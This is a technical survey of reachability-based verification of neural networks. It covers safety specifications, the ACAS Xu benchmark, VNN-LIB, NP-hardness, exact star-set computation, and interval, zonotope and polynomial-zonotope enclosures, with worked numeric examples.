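# Reachability-based verification of neural networks against safety specifications

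## Input sets, reachable sets and safety specifications

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network's outputs for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. Reachability-based methods do this by working out the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the input set, and then checking whether the safety specification allows all of those outputs. Researchers have applied these methods to image classifiers, systems that advise pilots, and networks that control physical systems.

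Testing can miss faults because the inputs form a continuum and a fault may lie between the tested points. Engineers ran 1.5 million simulated encounters on one aircraft collision-avoidance system, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that even this cannot rule out a fault in a neural network version of the system.

### Networks and their reachable sets

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer applies a linear map (it multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases) and then a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each component. With h₀ = x for the input, layer k computes

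hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + cₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights, cₖ the biases, and σ is the activation function. The network f is the composition of its layers. The last layer often has no activation function, so that the outputs can take any sign.

Much of the verification literature concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the activation function max(0, x). A ReLU node is active when it passes its value on unchanged and inactive when it returns zero. When the state of every node is fixed, the network computes a linear map plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes one such map on each.

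The input set X contains the inputs for which someone wants a guarantee. Often it is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. All images whose pixels each differ by at most δ from those of a given image x₀ form such a box, {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ}. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, define the output reachable set as everything the network produces from X:

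Y = f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}.

For example, the network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has one input, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output. It computes the absolute value of x, so the input set [−1, 2] has the reachable set [0, 2]. Reachable sets are harder to describe when a network has more outputs. The network applies a separate affine map to the part of X in each linear region, and the union of the resulting pieces is generally nonconvex even when X is a box.

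### Safe sets and classification

A safety specification states which outputs are acceptable for a given input set. Its usual form is a list of linear inequalities,

S = {y : Ay + b ≥ 0},

and the safe set S is then a convex polyhedron in output space. An output satisfies the whole list exactly when it satisfies each inequality, so a verifier can take the rows of A one at a time. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, do this and call s(y) = aᵀy + b the safety level of the output y. It is nonnegative exactly when y is safe. The verification question then comes down to a single number, the worst safety level over the reachable set:

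r* = inf {aᵀy + b : y ∈ Y}.

If r* ≥ 0, the network is safe. Suppose the absolute-value network must keep its output y at or below 2.5. The safety level is then 2.5 − y. Its lowest value for y in [0, 2] is 0.5, which is above zero, so the network meets the requirement.

Classification fits the same form. A classifier with m classes produces m scores and picks the class with the highest. To say that the class must remain k throughout the input set is to say that no rival score overtakes yₖ, which takes one inequality per rival:

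yₖ − yⱼ ≥ 0 for every j ≠ k.

For a classifier of the ten digits, requiring class k to score highest gives nine inequalities, one for each other class j. Each has safety level yₖ − yⱼ, which is zero where the two classes tie. The edge of the safe set is the classification boundary of class k, where k ties with another class for the highest score. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x₀ if it assigns the same class to every point in the box of radius δ around x₀.

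In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) applied this encoding to two small networks that detect faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. Each network has ten hidden nodes and four classes: no fault, or a fault at one of three levels of urgency. The specification puts an interval around each input value and requires the score of the target class to stay above the scores of the other three.

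### ACAS Xu and the format of a specification

The most familiar test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a burden for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in all, and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities of the previous section are reversed.

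Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The fifth says that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. It concerns the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and no time left before vertical separation is lost, and its input set is this box:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 250 to 400 feet |
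| Direction of the intruder, counterclockwise from the aircraft's heading | 0.2 to 0.4 radians |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians |
| Speed of the aircraft | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 400 feet per second |

The safe set is defined by four inequalities, yⱼ − y(strong right) ≥ 0, one for each other advisory. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, proved the property in 19,355 seconds, a little over five hours.

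Some properties have a non-convex safe set. The third property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. An output is safe if at least one of the other four advisories scores lower, so the safe set is a union of four half-spaces. The unsafe set, where "clear of conflict" scores lower than or equal to each of the other four, is a convex polyhedron. Checking whether any output falls in the unsafe set is therefore simpler than checking whether all outputs lie in the safe set.

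The standard file format for specifications, VNN-LIB, takes this second view throughout. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample: it states the bounds on the inputs together with the negation of the desired property. If the solver finds the description unsatisfiable, the property holds, and if it finds an input that fits, that input is a violation. Negation turns "every rival score is at least as high" into "some rival score is lower". With strong right as output number 4, the fifth ACAS Xu property contains these lines, among others:

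```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 250.0) (<= X[0] 400.0)))
(assert (or (< Y[0] Y[4]) (< Y[1] Y[4])
            (< Y[2] Y[4]) (< Y[3] Y[4])))
```

Version 1.0 of the format had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the new version's grammar, its type system and the mathematical meaning of each query. Queries can now refer to several networks or to values inside a network.

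ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the annual competition's organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), list 186 ACAS Xu instances: four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each. Solvers had 116 seconds for each instance, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished.

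### Enclosures, soundness and completeness

Computing Y exactly usually takes too much computation. Xiang and colleagues therefore look for a larger and simpler set Ỹ that contains all of Y, which they call an output reachable set estimation and others call an over-approximation or enclosure. They prove in a lemma that if Ỹ contains no unsafe output, then the network is safe, since any unsafe output in Y would also be in Ỹ.

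The converse fails, because the unsafe part of an enclosure may contain only outputs that the network never produces. For the absolute-value network on [−1, 2], bounding the two hidden nodes separately gives [0, 2] for the first and [0, 1] for the second, which add up to the enclosure [0, 3]. The true maximum is 2, because the two nodes are never positive together, but the separate bounds don't account for this. Under the requirement y ≤ 2.5, the enclosure has a worst safety level of −0.5, although the network is safe with a margin of 0.5. Splitting the input set at zero fixes this, because the two parts have enclosures [0, 1] and [0, 2], which both satisfy the requirement.

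An enclosure that lies partly outside the safe set therefore doesn't show whether the network is safe. The network may be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too loose.

A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers safe or unsafe. A method that computes one enclosure and applies the lemma is sound but not complete, because it has to answer "unknown" when the enclosure contains both safe and unsafe outputs. Reluplex, as an abstract procedure, is both sound and complete for ReLU networks.

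A verifier's implementation may be unsound even when its algorithm is proved sound, because the proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and state that their implementation does not guarantee soundness. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit, since declaring the variables as `real` permits the solver to ignore rounding. Numerical error also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so one solver could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, only a counterexample that meets the original constraints exactly can overrule a proof.

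### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The problem is to decide, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some permitted input leads to an output that meets the output constraints. If those constraints describe unsafe outputs, such an input is a counterexample to safety. NP-complete means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a method fast on every instance would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems with no known fast method.

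The repaired proof uses the state of each ReLU node, active or inactive, as the certificate. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that it has few enough digits to check quickly.

For hardness, the proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of three true-or-false statements holds, and the problem is to make all clauses true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x expresses "not x", and

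1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The sum over m clauses is m exactly when every clause holds. It remains to keep the inputs, which are real numbers, at 0 or 1. For this the network also computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ for each input, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the output constraints require it to be zero. The network can then reach the required output if and only if the formula has a solution. The corresponding device in the 2017 proof failed, since it let through every value between 0 and 1.

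Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty does not depend on depth. It depends on the number of ReLU nodes, and for any fixed bound on that number the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real instances can be far easier than this worst case. On the fifth property, Reluplex had to split into cases 58,914 times and never went more than 46 levels deep.

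Larger input sets can also take longer to verify. At one of five test points, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1.

### Every input or a random input

Everything so far concerns guarantees for every input in X. Anderson and Sojoudi also consider a weaker kind, in which the input is random with a known distribution on X. Instead of r*, they ask for the largest level r such that

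P(aᵀf(x) + b ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. This level is never below r*. If it is nonnegative, a randomly drawn input gives a safe output with probability at least 1 − ε.

The containment lemma has a probabilistic counterpart. An ε-cover is a region that contains the output of a random input with probability at least 1 − ε. If an ε-cover lies inside the safe set, the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Unlike an enclosure, an ε-cover may leave out part of the reachable set.

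The appropriate guarantee depends on where the inputs come from. Sensor noise may follow a distribution that engineers can model, but an attacker who chooses the input will look for the small fraction of inputs that a probabilistic guarantee does not cover. Checking the inequalities of a specification one at a time also weakens a probabilistic guarantee. If each of nine inequalities holds with probability 0.99, the union bound guarantees only that all nine hold with probability at least 0.91.

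### Localisation and certification

Reachability-based verification involves two tasks. *Localisation* means finding a region of output space that contains all of the network's outputs, or contains a random output with high probability. *Certification* means establishing that the outputs are safe, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Exact localisation would also settle whether the outputs are safe, but an approximate region, even a tight one, can fail to certify a safe network.

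*Two-step verification* first localises the outputs by computing a region without using the specification, then certifies by checking that region against the safe set. For the absolute-value network, it computes [0, 3] and then compares it with the limit of 2.5. *Direct verification* uses the specification in the computation. It might bound the safety level 2.5 − f(x) from below over the input set, or search for an input that makes this level negative. It can stop as soon as the sign is certain, even if little else is known about where the outputs lie.

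## Computing the reachable set exactly

Unlike an enclosure, the exact reachable set contains only outputs that the network can produce. For a ReLU network and a polyhedral input set, it is a union of finitely many convex polyhedra, so a computer can store it.

### Why the pieces are polyhedra

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, prove this one layer at a time. A layer of n neurons applies ReLU to each entry of a vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ). Each zᵢ is either positive or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. Fixing one pattern adds n linear inequalities, so the part of a polyhedron with that pattern is also a polyhedron. On this part, ReLU is a linear map that multiplies z by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive entry and a 0 for each of the others.

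Linear maps take polyhedra to polyhedra, so the layer turns one polyhedron into at most 2ⁿ polyhedra, and the next layer can split each of these again. The union of all the polyhedra after the last layer is exactly the reachable set.

The argument works for any activation function with finitely many linear parts. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) works out the details for several, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

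### One layer, step by step

Many of the 2ⁿ patterns never occur, so going through the whole list wastes work. Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, treat the neurons one after another instead. In the version that Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) give in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, each set that enters a layer goes through these steps:

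1. Apply the layer's linear map, z = Wh + c, to the whole set.
2. Find out which signs the first neuron's input z₁ takes on the set. If z₁ is never negative, leave the set alone. If it is never positive, set that coordinate to zero everywhere.
3. If z₁ takes both signs, cut the set along z₁ = 0. Keep the part with z₁ ≥ 0 as it is, and in the other part set z₁ to zero.
4. Do the same for the next neuron, on every piece. After the last neuron, pass all pieces on to the next layer.

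An output layer without an activation function needs only the first step. The order in which neurons within a layer are processed doesn't change the final set. The pieces don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them at once.

The difficulty is how to store the polyhedra. If they are stored as lists of inequalities, a cut is easy because it adds one inequality, but a general linear map takes a lot of computation. Storing vertices instead makes the map easy, because it only moves each vertex, but makes cuts hard. The early polyhedron methods switched back and forth between the two descriptions, and *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) names these conversions as a main reason for their slowness. A box around an image of 784 pixels, for example, has 1,568 inequalities but 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices. Yang and colleagues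 instead store every face of a polyhedron, from vertices upwards, and record which faces contain which. They can then find a cut by checking which side of it each vertex lies on.

### Star sets

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the conversions with a different description. A star set has a centre q, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients of those vectors:

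Θ = {q + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Gα ≤ g}.

Any bounded polyhedron {x : Gx ≤ g} is a star set with centre zero, the unit vectors as basis vectors, and the coordinates of x as coefficients.

Each operation of the layer algorithm now changes only one part of the description:

- The linear map Wz + c replaces the centre by Wq + c and each basis vector vⱼ by Wvⱼ. The constraints stay the same.
- The i-th coordinate of a point in the star is qᵢ + Σⱼ αⱼvⱼᵢ, where vⱼᵢ is the i-th entry of vⱼ. A cut at zero requires this expression to be ≥ 0 or ≤ 0, which is one more linear constraint on α. The centre and the basis stay the same.
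- Setting the i-th coordinate to zero means putting a zero in the i-th entry of the centre and of every basis vector.

The slowest step is finding which signs a neuron's input can take. This requires solving two linear programs, one to minimise and one to maximise a linear expression in α under linear constraints. These programs stay fairly small because the number of coefficients never grows and each neuron adds at most one constraint to a piece. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so its stars have five coefficients in every layer, although each hidden layer has 50 neurons.

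### A worked example

The absolute-value network, now with x in [−1, 1], has hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The input star has centre 0, the single basis vector 1, and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so α = x.

The first linear map sends x to (x, −x). The star now has centre (0, 0) and basis vector (1, −1), and describes the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The first neuron's input is α, which takes both signs, so the algorithm cuts the star at α = 0. On each piece, the second neuron's input, −α, has only one sign, so the algorithm does not need to cut again.

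| | Piece with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | Piece with −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first neuron | (α, −α) | (0, −α) |
| After the second neuron | (α, 0) | (0, −α) |
| Output h₁ + h₂ | α | −α |
| Range of the output | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The exact reachable set is the union of the two ranges, [0, 1]. Both pieces produce the same outputs from different inputs. Separate bounds on the two neurons would give the looser range [0, 2], because they ignore the neurons' shared dependence on α, which the star preserves.

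### Checking the pieces and recovering the unsafe inputs

On a star, the safety level aᵀy + b equals aᵀq + b + Σⱼ αⱼaᵀvⱼ, which is linear in α. A linear program can therefore find its minimum on each piece, and the smallest of these minima is the worst safety level r*. If the example's output must stay at or below 1.5, the safety level is 1.5 − α on the first piece and 1.5 + α on the second. Both have a minimum of 0.5, so the network is safe.

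When a specification describes the unsafe set as a polyhedron, as the third ACAS Xu property does, the verifier adds its inequalities to the constraints of each piece and checks whether any α satisfies them all. The network is safe if no piece has such an α.

If the limit is lowered to 0.8, the minimum becomes −0.2 on both pieces, so the network is unsafe. The unsafe outputs come from α > 0.8 on the first piece and α < −0.8 on the second. Since α is the input x, the unsafe inputs are exactly those in [−1, −0.8) and (0.8, 1]. The same method works for any network because the algorithm only adds constraints on α, so putting the unsafe coefficients back into the original input star gives every unsafe input. A solver such as Reluplex, by contrast, returns a single counterexample.

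Tran and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network with a property they altered so that the network would violate it. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 reached the unsafe region, and assembling the complete set of unsafe inputs from those 60 took about one second. Tran and colleagues suggest using such sets to generate examples for retraining.

### How the number of pieces grows

Each neuron can at most double the number of pieces, so a network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ pieces. In the worst case, the verifier must solve 2ⁿ linear programs for the safety check alone.

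The actual number of pieces is usually far below the bound. Xiang and colleagues computed the reachable set of a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, for inputs in the cube [−1, 1]³. The bound is 2⁴⁹, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, but the set had only 1,250 pieces. The calculation took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer and 705 seconds with four cores in parallel. Part of the gap is due to geometry, because the seven neurons of the first layer correspond to seven planes in the input space, and seven planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions, not 2⁷ = 128. Some of those regions lie outside the cube, and the first layer produced 20 pieces.

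Depth can still make the number of linear pieces grow exponentially, even with a single input. The function 2|x| − 1 needs two ReLU neurons and maps each half of [−1, 1] onto the whole interval. Each additional copy applied to the output doubles the number of pieces, so 20 copies, with 40 neurons in total, give 2²⁰ pieces. The reachable set is still [−1, 1], but an exact method that enumerates the pieces computes that interval about a million times.

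The reachable set can be described more compactly, but analysing it remains difficult. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, store the whole set as one object, similar to a star but with some coefficients restricted to −1 or 1. A network of n neurons adds n of these binary coefficients, 4n ordinary ones and a number of constraints that grows linearly with n. Each choice of binary coefficients selects one piece of the set, so the object can represent up to 2ⁿ pieces, and a mixed-integer solver has to search among them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) limits the number of binary coefficients by treating only selected neurons exactly, so the result is an enclosure rather than the exact set.

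### The ACAS Xu experiments

The first star-set experiments covered 17 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, all of them safe. Tran and colleagues compared exact star sets with Reluplex and with the polyhedron method, which had a limit of one hour per case. They ran the two reachability methods on 90 processor cores.

| Method | Cases settled | Time per settled case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 17 of 17 | 6 to 1,481 seconds |
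| Reluplex | 17 of 17 | 42 to 5,986 seconds |
| Polyhedra | 10 of 17 | 233 to 2,759 seconds |

Star sets were on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, but much of the speedup came from running them on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not run in parallel. In one case rerun on a single core, star sets took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, star sets took 80 seconds.

The gain over polyhedra is easier to attribute. Tran and colleagues had earlier verified the third property with polyhedra on three networks, using four cores. In a later paper on their verification tool, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, report star-set times for the same networks, also on four cores and with the same model of processor. Both methods found exactly the same number of pieces:

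| Network | Pieces | Time with polyhedra | Time with star sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-4 | 345 | 4,638 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 2-9 | 188 | 2,138 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 5-9 | 107 | 1,037 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

The star sets were 500 to 1,900 times faster. Some of the speedup came from other improvements, because the 2020 code also solved fewer linear programs, but none came from the number of pieces.

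The NNV paper also reports results for the third and fourth properties on all 45 networks. Exact star sets settled every case, taking 1,371 seconds for the third property and 470 seconds for the fourth. Reluplex took 28,454 and 11,880 seconds. ReluVal, which encloses the outputs in intervals and splits the input set where the intervals are too loose, was faster than both, at 416 and 27 seconds. With star sets, the number of pieces for the third property ranged from 88 to 70,631, and the time from 1.8 to 399 seconds.

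Bak and colleagues then made the exact method much faster without reducing the number of pieces. They carry a sample point and a looser enclosing set along with each star. The point shows one sign that a neuron's input can take, and the set's ranges can be computed using only additions, so many linear programs become unnecessary. They also follow one piece through to the output before starting on the next, so they find a violation early if there is one. Their tool settled all 180 cases of the first four properties, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. On the ninth property, their tool and NNV both explored 338,600 pieces, but their tool took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576.

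### No lost certificates, but a cost in time

When the computed set is exact, the network is safe if and only if every piece lies in the safe set. Two-step verification can then certify every safe network, even though its first step ignores the specification. The exact set also preserves the relations between outputs, which are lost when each output is given a separate range. On network 2-9, Tran and colleagues defined a small region of strong-left and strong-right scores as unsafe. The region lay within the output ranges that another tool, Sherlock, had computed, so those ranges could not show whether the network was safe. The exact set did not intersect the region, which showed that it was. The same set can be checked against any number of other specifications on the same inputs, whereas Reluplex has to start again for each.

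Ignoring the specification slows the exact method down. The first ACAS Xu property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay at or below 1,500, and Bak and colleagues point out that on one of the networks this score never reaches 1. A coarse bound is therefore enough to prove the property, and Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, proves it quickly this way. The exact method still works through every piece, and Neurify was clearly faster on this property.

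Exact computation can take prohibitively long on larger networks. Tran and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation of a digit image that leaves its classification unchanged. The exact star-set method finished within an hour on a network with 140 neurons, but not on one with 250. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems and very large networks.

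## Enclosing the reachable set layer by layer

Exact computation becomes slow because each cut can double the number of pieces. Enclosure methods avoid the cuts by passing a single set of a simple shape through the network. When a layer would change that shape, they replace the result with a larger set of the original shape that contains it.

Let Lₖ be the function that layer k computes. Starting from H₀ = X, the verifier finds for each layer a set Hₖ that contains Lₖ(Hₖ₋₁). The last set contains the reachable set, as *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) states in a proposition. This holds for sets of any shape, but the shape affects how much the sets grow and how long the computation takes.

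In the two-neuron example, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), with x in [−1, 1]. The sum h₁ + h₂ has the exact range [0, 1], and the difference h₁ − h₂, which equals x, has the exact range [−1, 1].

### Intervals

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the neurons of the previous layer lie in the intervals [aⱼ, bⱼ], and a neuron has weights wⱼ, bias c and activation function σ. If σ never decreases, the neuron's output lies between

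σ(c + Σⱼ min(wⱼaⱼ, wⱼbⱼ)) and σ(c + Σⱼ max(wⱼaⱼ, wⱼbⱼ)),

as Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, prove. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1]. As before, this gives the loose range [0, 2] for the sum, but the range it gives for the difference, [−1, 1], is exact.

A box contains no information about how one neuron depends on another, so it can lose precision even through a linear map. Goubault and Putot's lecture slides, *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, give an example with two inputs and two layers. Each layer maps (p, q) to (p + q, p − q), with a ReLU between the layers. The network predicts class 1 if the first output is at least as large as the second.

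For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0), intervals give the output ranges [1.6, 2.4] and [−0.4, 0.4], which proves that the class stays the same. Within 0.3 of (1, 0), they give [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2], which overlap, so the proof fails. Yet every ReLU input is still positive, so the network doubles its two inputs, and the true ranges, [1.4, 2.6] and [−0.6, 0.6], do not overlap.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, whose coefficients vary independently:

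Z = {c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₚgₚ : −1 ≤ εⱼ ≤ 1}.

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Applying a linear map to its centre and generators gives the exact image. The range of the i-th coordinate is cᵢ ± Σⱼ |gⱼᵢ|, where gⱼᵢ is the i-th entry of gⱼ, so computing it requires no linear program. In Goubault and Putot's example with a radius of 0.3, the two outputs are 2 + 0.6ε₁ and 0.6ε₂, which proves that the class stays the same.

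A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input z takes both signs. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the zonotope method encloses the graph of max(0, z) between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is λ = u/(u − l). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin:

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λ(z − l).

The neuron's output then becomes

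h = λz + μ + μη, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and −1 ≤ η ≤ 1.

Each such neuron gets its own new coefficient η. Goubault and Putot credit this formula to a 2018 paper by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues.

In the two-neuron example, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼:

h₁ = ½x + ¼ + ¼η₁ and h₂ = −½x + ¼ + ¼η₂.

The terms with x cancel in the sum, leaving ½ + ¼η₁ + ¼η₂, and the resulting range of [0, 1] is exact. The difference is x + ¼η₁ − ¼η₂, with range [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide. The excess comes from the lower line, which is negative for negative z. At x = 1 it lets h₂ fall to −½, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

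Intervals are therefore better for the difference and zonotopes for the sum. Changing the slope does not remove this trade-off. Goubault and Putot point out that λ = u/(u − l) gives the band with the smallest area, but that no slope gives a band contained in all the others. With slope zero, the band is the interval [0, u]. A verifier can compute both a box and a zonotope and intersect them, since both contain the reachable set. In the example, this gives the exact ranges of the sum and the difference.

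Two papers from 2026 apply this kind of enclosure to new problems. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* extends zonotopes to robustness that is not limited to the neighborhood of one chosen input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* verifies language models with CORA, a toolbox that replaces each activation function with a slope, an offset and an error interval.

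### Approximate star sets

Star sets allow further linear constraints on the coefficients, so they can enclose a ReLU more tightly than a band does. Besides their exact method, Tran and colleagues give an approximate one that never cuts a star. For each ReLU whose input z takes both signs, it adds a new coefficient h with three constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

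In the example, the upper constraints are h₁ ≤ ½(1 + x) and h₂ ≤ ½(1 − x), so the sum is at most 1. It is at least 0 because neither term is negative. The difference is at most ½(1 + x), which never exceeds 1, and by symmetry it is at least −1. These bounds give the exact ranges of the sum and the difference.

The star still contains pairs that the network cannot produce. At x = 0 it allows h₁ = h₂ = ½, although at least one of the two neurons is always zero. The network therefore satisfies a specification that h₁ and h₂ never both exceed 0.4, but the star is too loose to prove this. Any other convex enclosure would be too, because it must contain (½, ½), the midpoint of the true outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

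The tighter shape takes more computation. Each ReLU that needs a triangle adds coefficients and constraints, which enlarge the linear programs used to find the bounds l and u. Tran and colleagues compared three enclosures on the 17 safe ACAS Xu cases, using one processor core and their own implementations. One of the enclosures, DeepPoly, keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of its two lower sides.

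| Enclosure | Cases proved safe | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5 of 17 | 0.05 to 0.10 seconds |
| DeepPoly | 6 of 17 | 5.3 to 6.4 seconds |
| Approximate star sets | 16 of 17 | 5.5 to 13.8 seconds |

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope can have curved sides and need not be convex. Some of its coefficients may appear in powers and products:

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼqⱼ, with all αₖ and βⱼ in [−1, 1].

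The exponents Eₖᵢ are whole numbers, and the vectors gᵢ and qⱼ are generators. Each βⱼ appears in only one term and typically represents an approximation error.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each activation function by a quadratic function g. They then bound the difference between the two functions on [l, u] and add this bound as an error term. For a ReLU, one of their choices of g has zero value and zero slope at l, and equals u at u.

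With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives g(z) = ¼(z + 1)², which exceeds max(0, z) by at most ¼ and never falls below it, so the error spans an interval of width ¼, compared with ½ for the zonotope. The sum g(x) + g(−x) is ½x² + ½, and subtracting errors of up to ½ in total gives [0, 1]. The difference g(x) − g(−x) is x, and the errors widen its range to [−1.25, 1.25].

| Enclosure | Range of h₁ + h₂ | Range of h₁ − h₂ |
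|---|---|---|
| Exact reachable set | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotope | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Approximate star set | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Polynomial zonotope | [0, 1] | [−1.25, 1.25] |

The approximate star does best here, but polynomial zonotopes have an advantage when the reachable set is curved. On small random networks with two inputs and 50 hidden neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues found that polynomial zonotopes matched the nonconvex reachable set more closely than zonotopes or approximate stars.

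Their weakness is that the number of terms grows quickly. Squaring a sum of m terms produces m(m + 1)/2 squares and products, which are added to the original m terms. Five initial terms therefore become 20 after one layer, 230 after two and 26,795 after three, unless the method merges or drops some. On the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations only in the first two layers and linear ones after that.

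Researchers continue to use and refine these sets. The 2026 paper on analog networks uses them to account for manufacturing variations in the circuits. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses them in estimating position and orientation from images because they balance precision and computation time well. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) limits the total degree of the terms, stores the remaining errors in an interval box, and evaluates its enclosures by their volume.

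### How errors accumulate

Each layer receives the enlarged set from the previous layer, including values the network cannot produce, and adds its own error. Verification researchers call this build-up the wrapping effect. In ReLU networks, error from earlier layers also increases the error that later layers add, because wider sets mean that more ReLU inputs could be either positive or negative, which requires more approximation.

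Interval errors can grow quickly when a network repeatedly applies Goubault and Putot's linear map, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. The interval width doubles at each layer, while the true width doubles only every two layers. After 20 layers, the intervals are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Zonotopes remain exact here because the network is linear on the input set.

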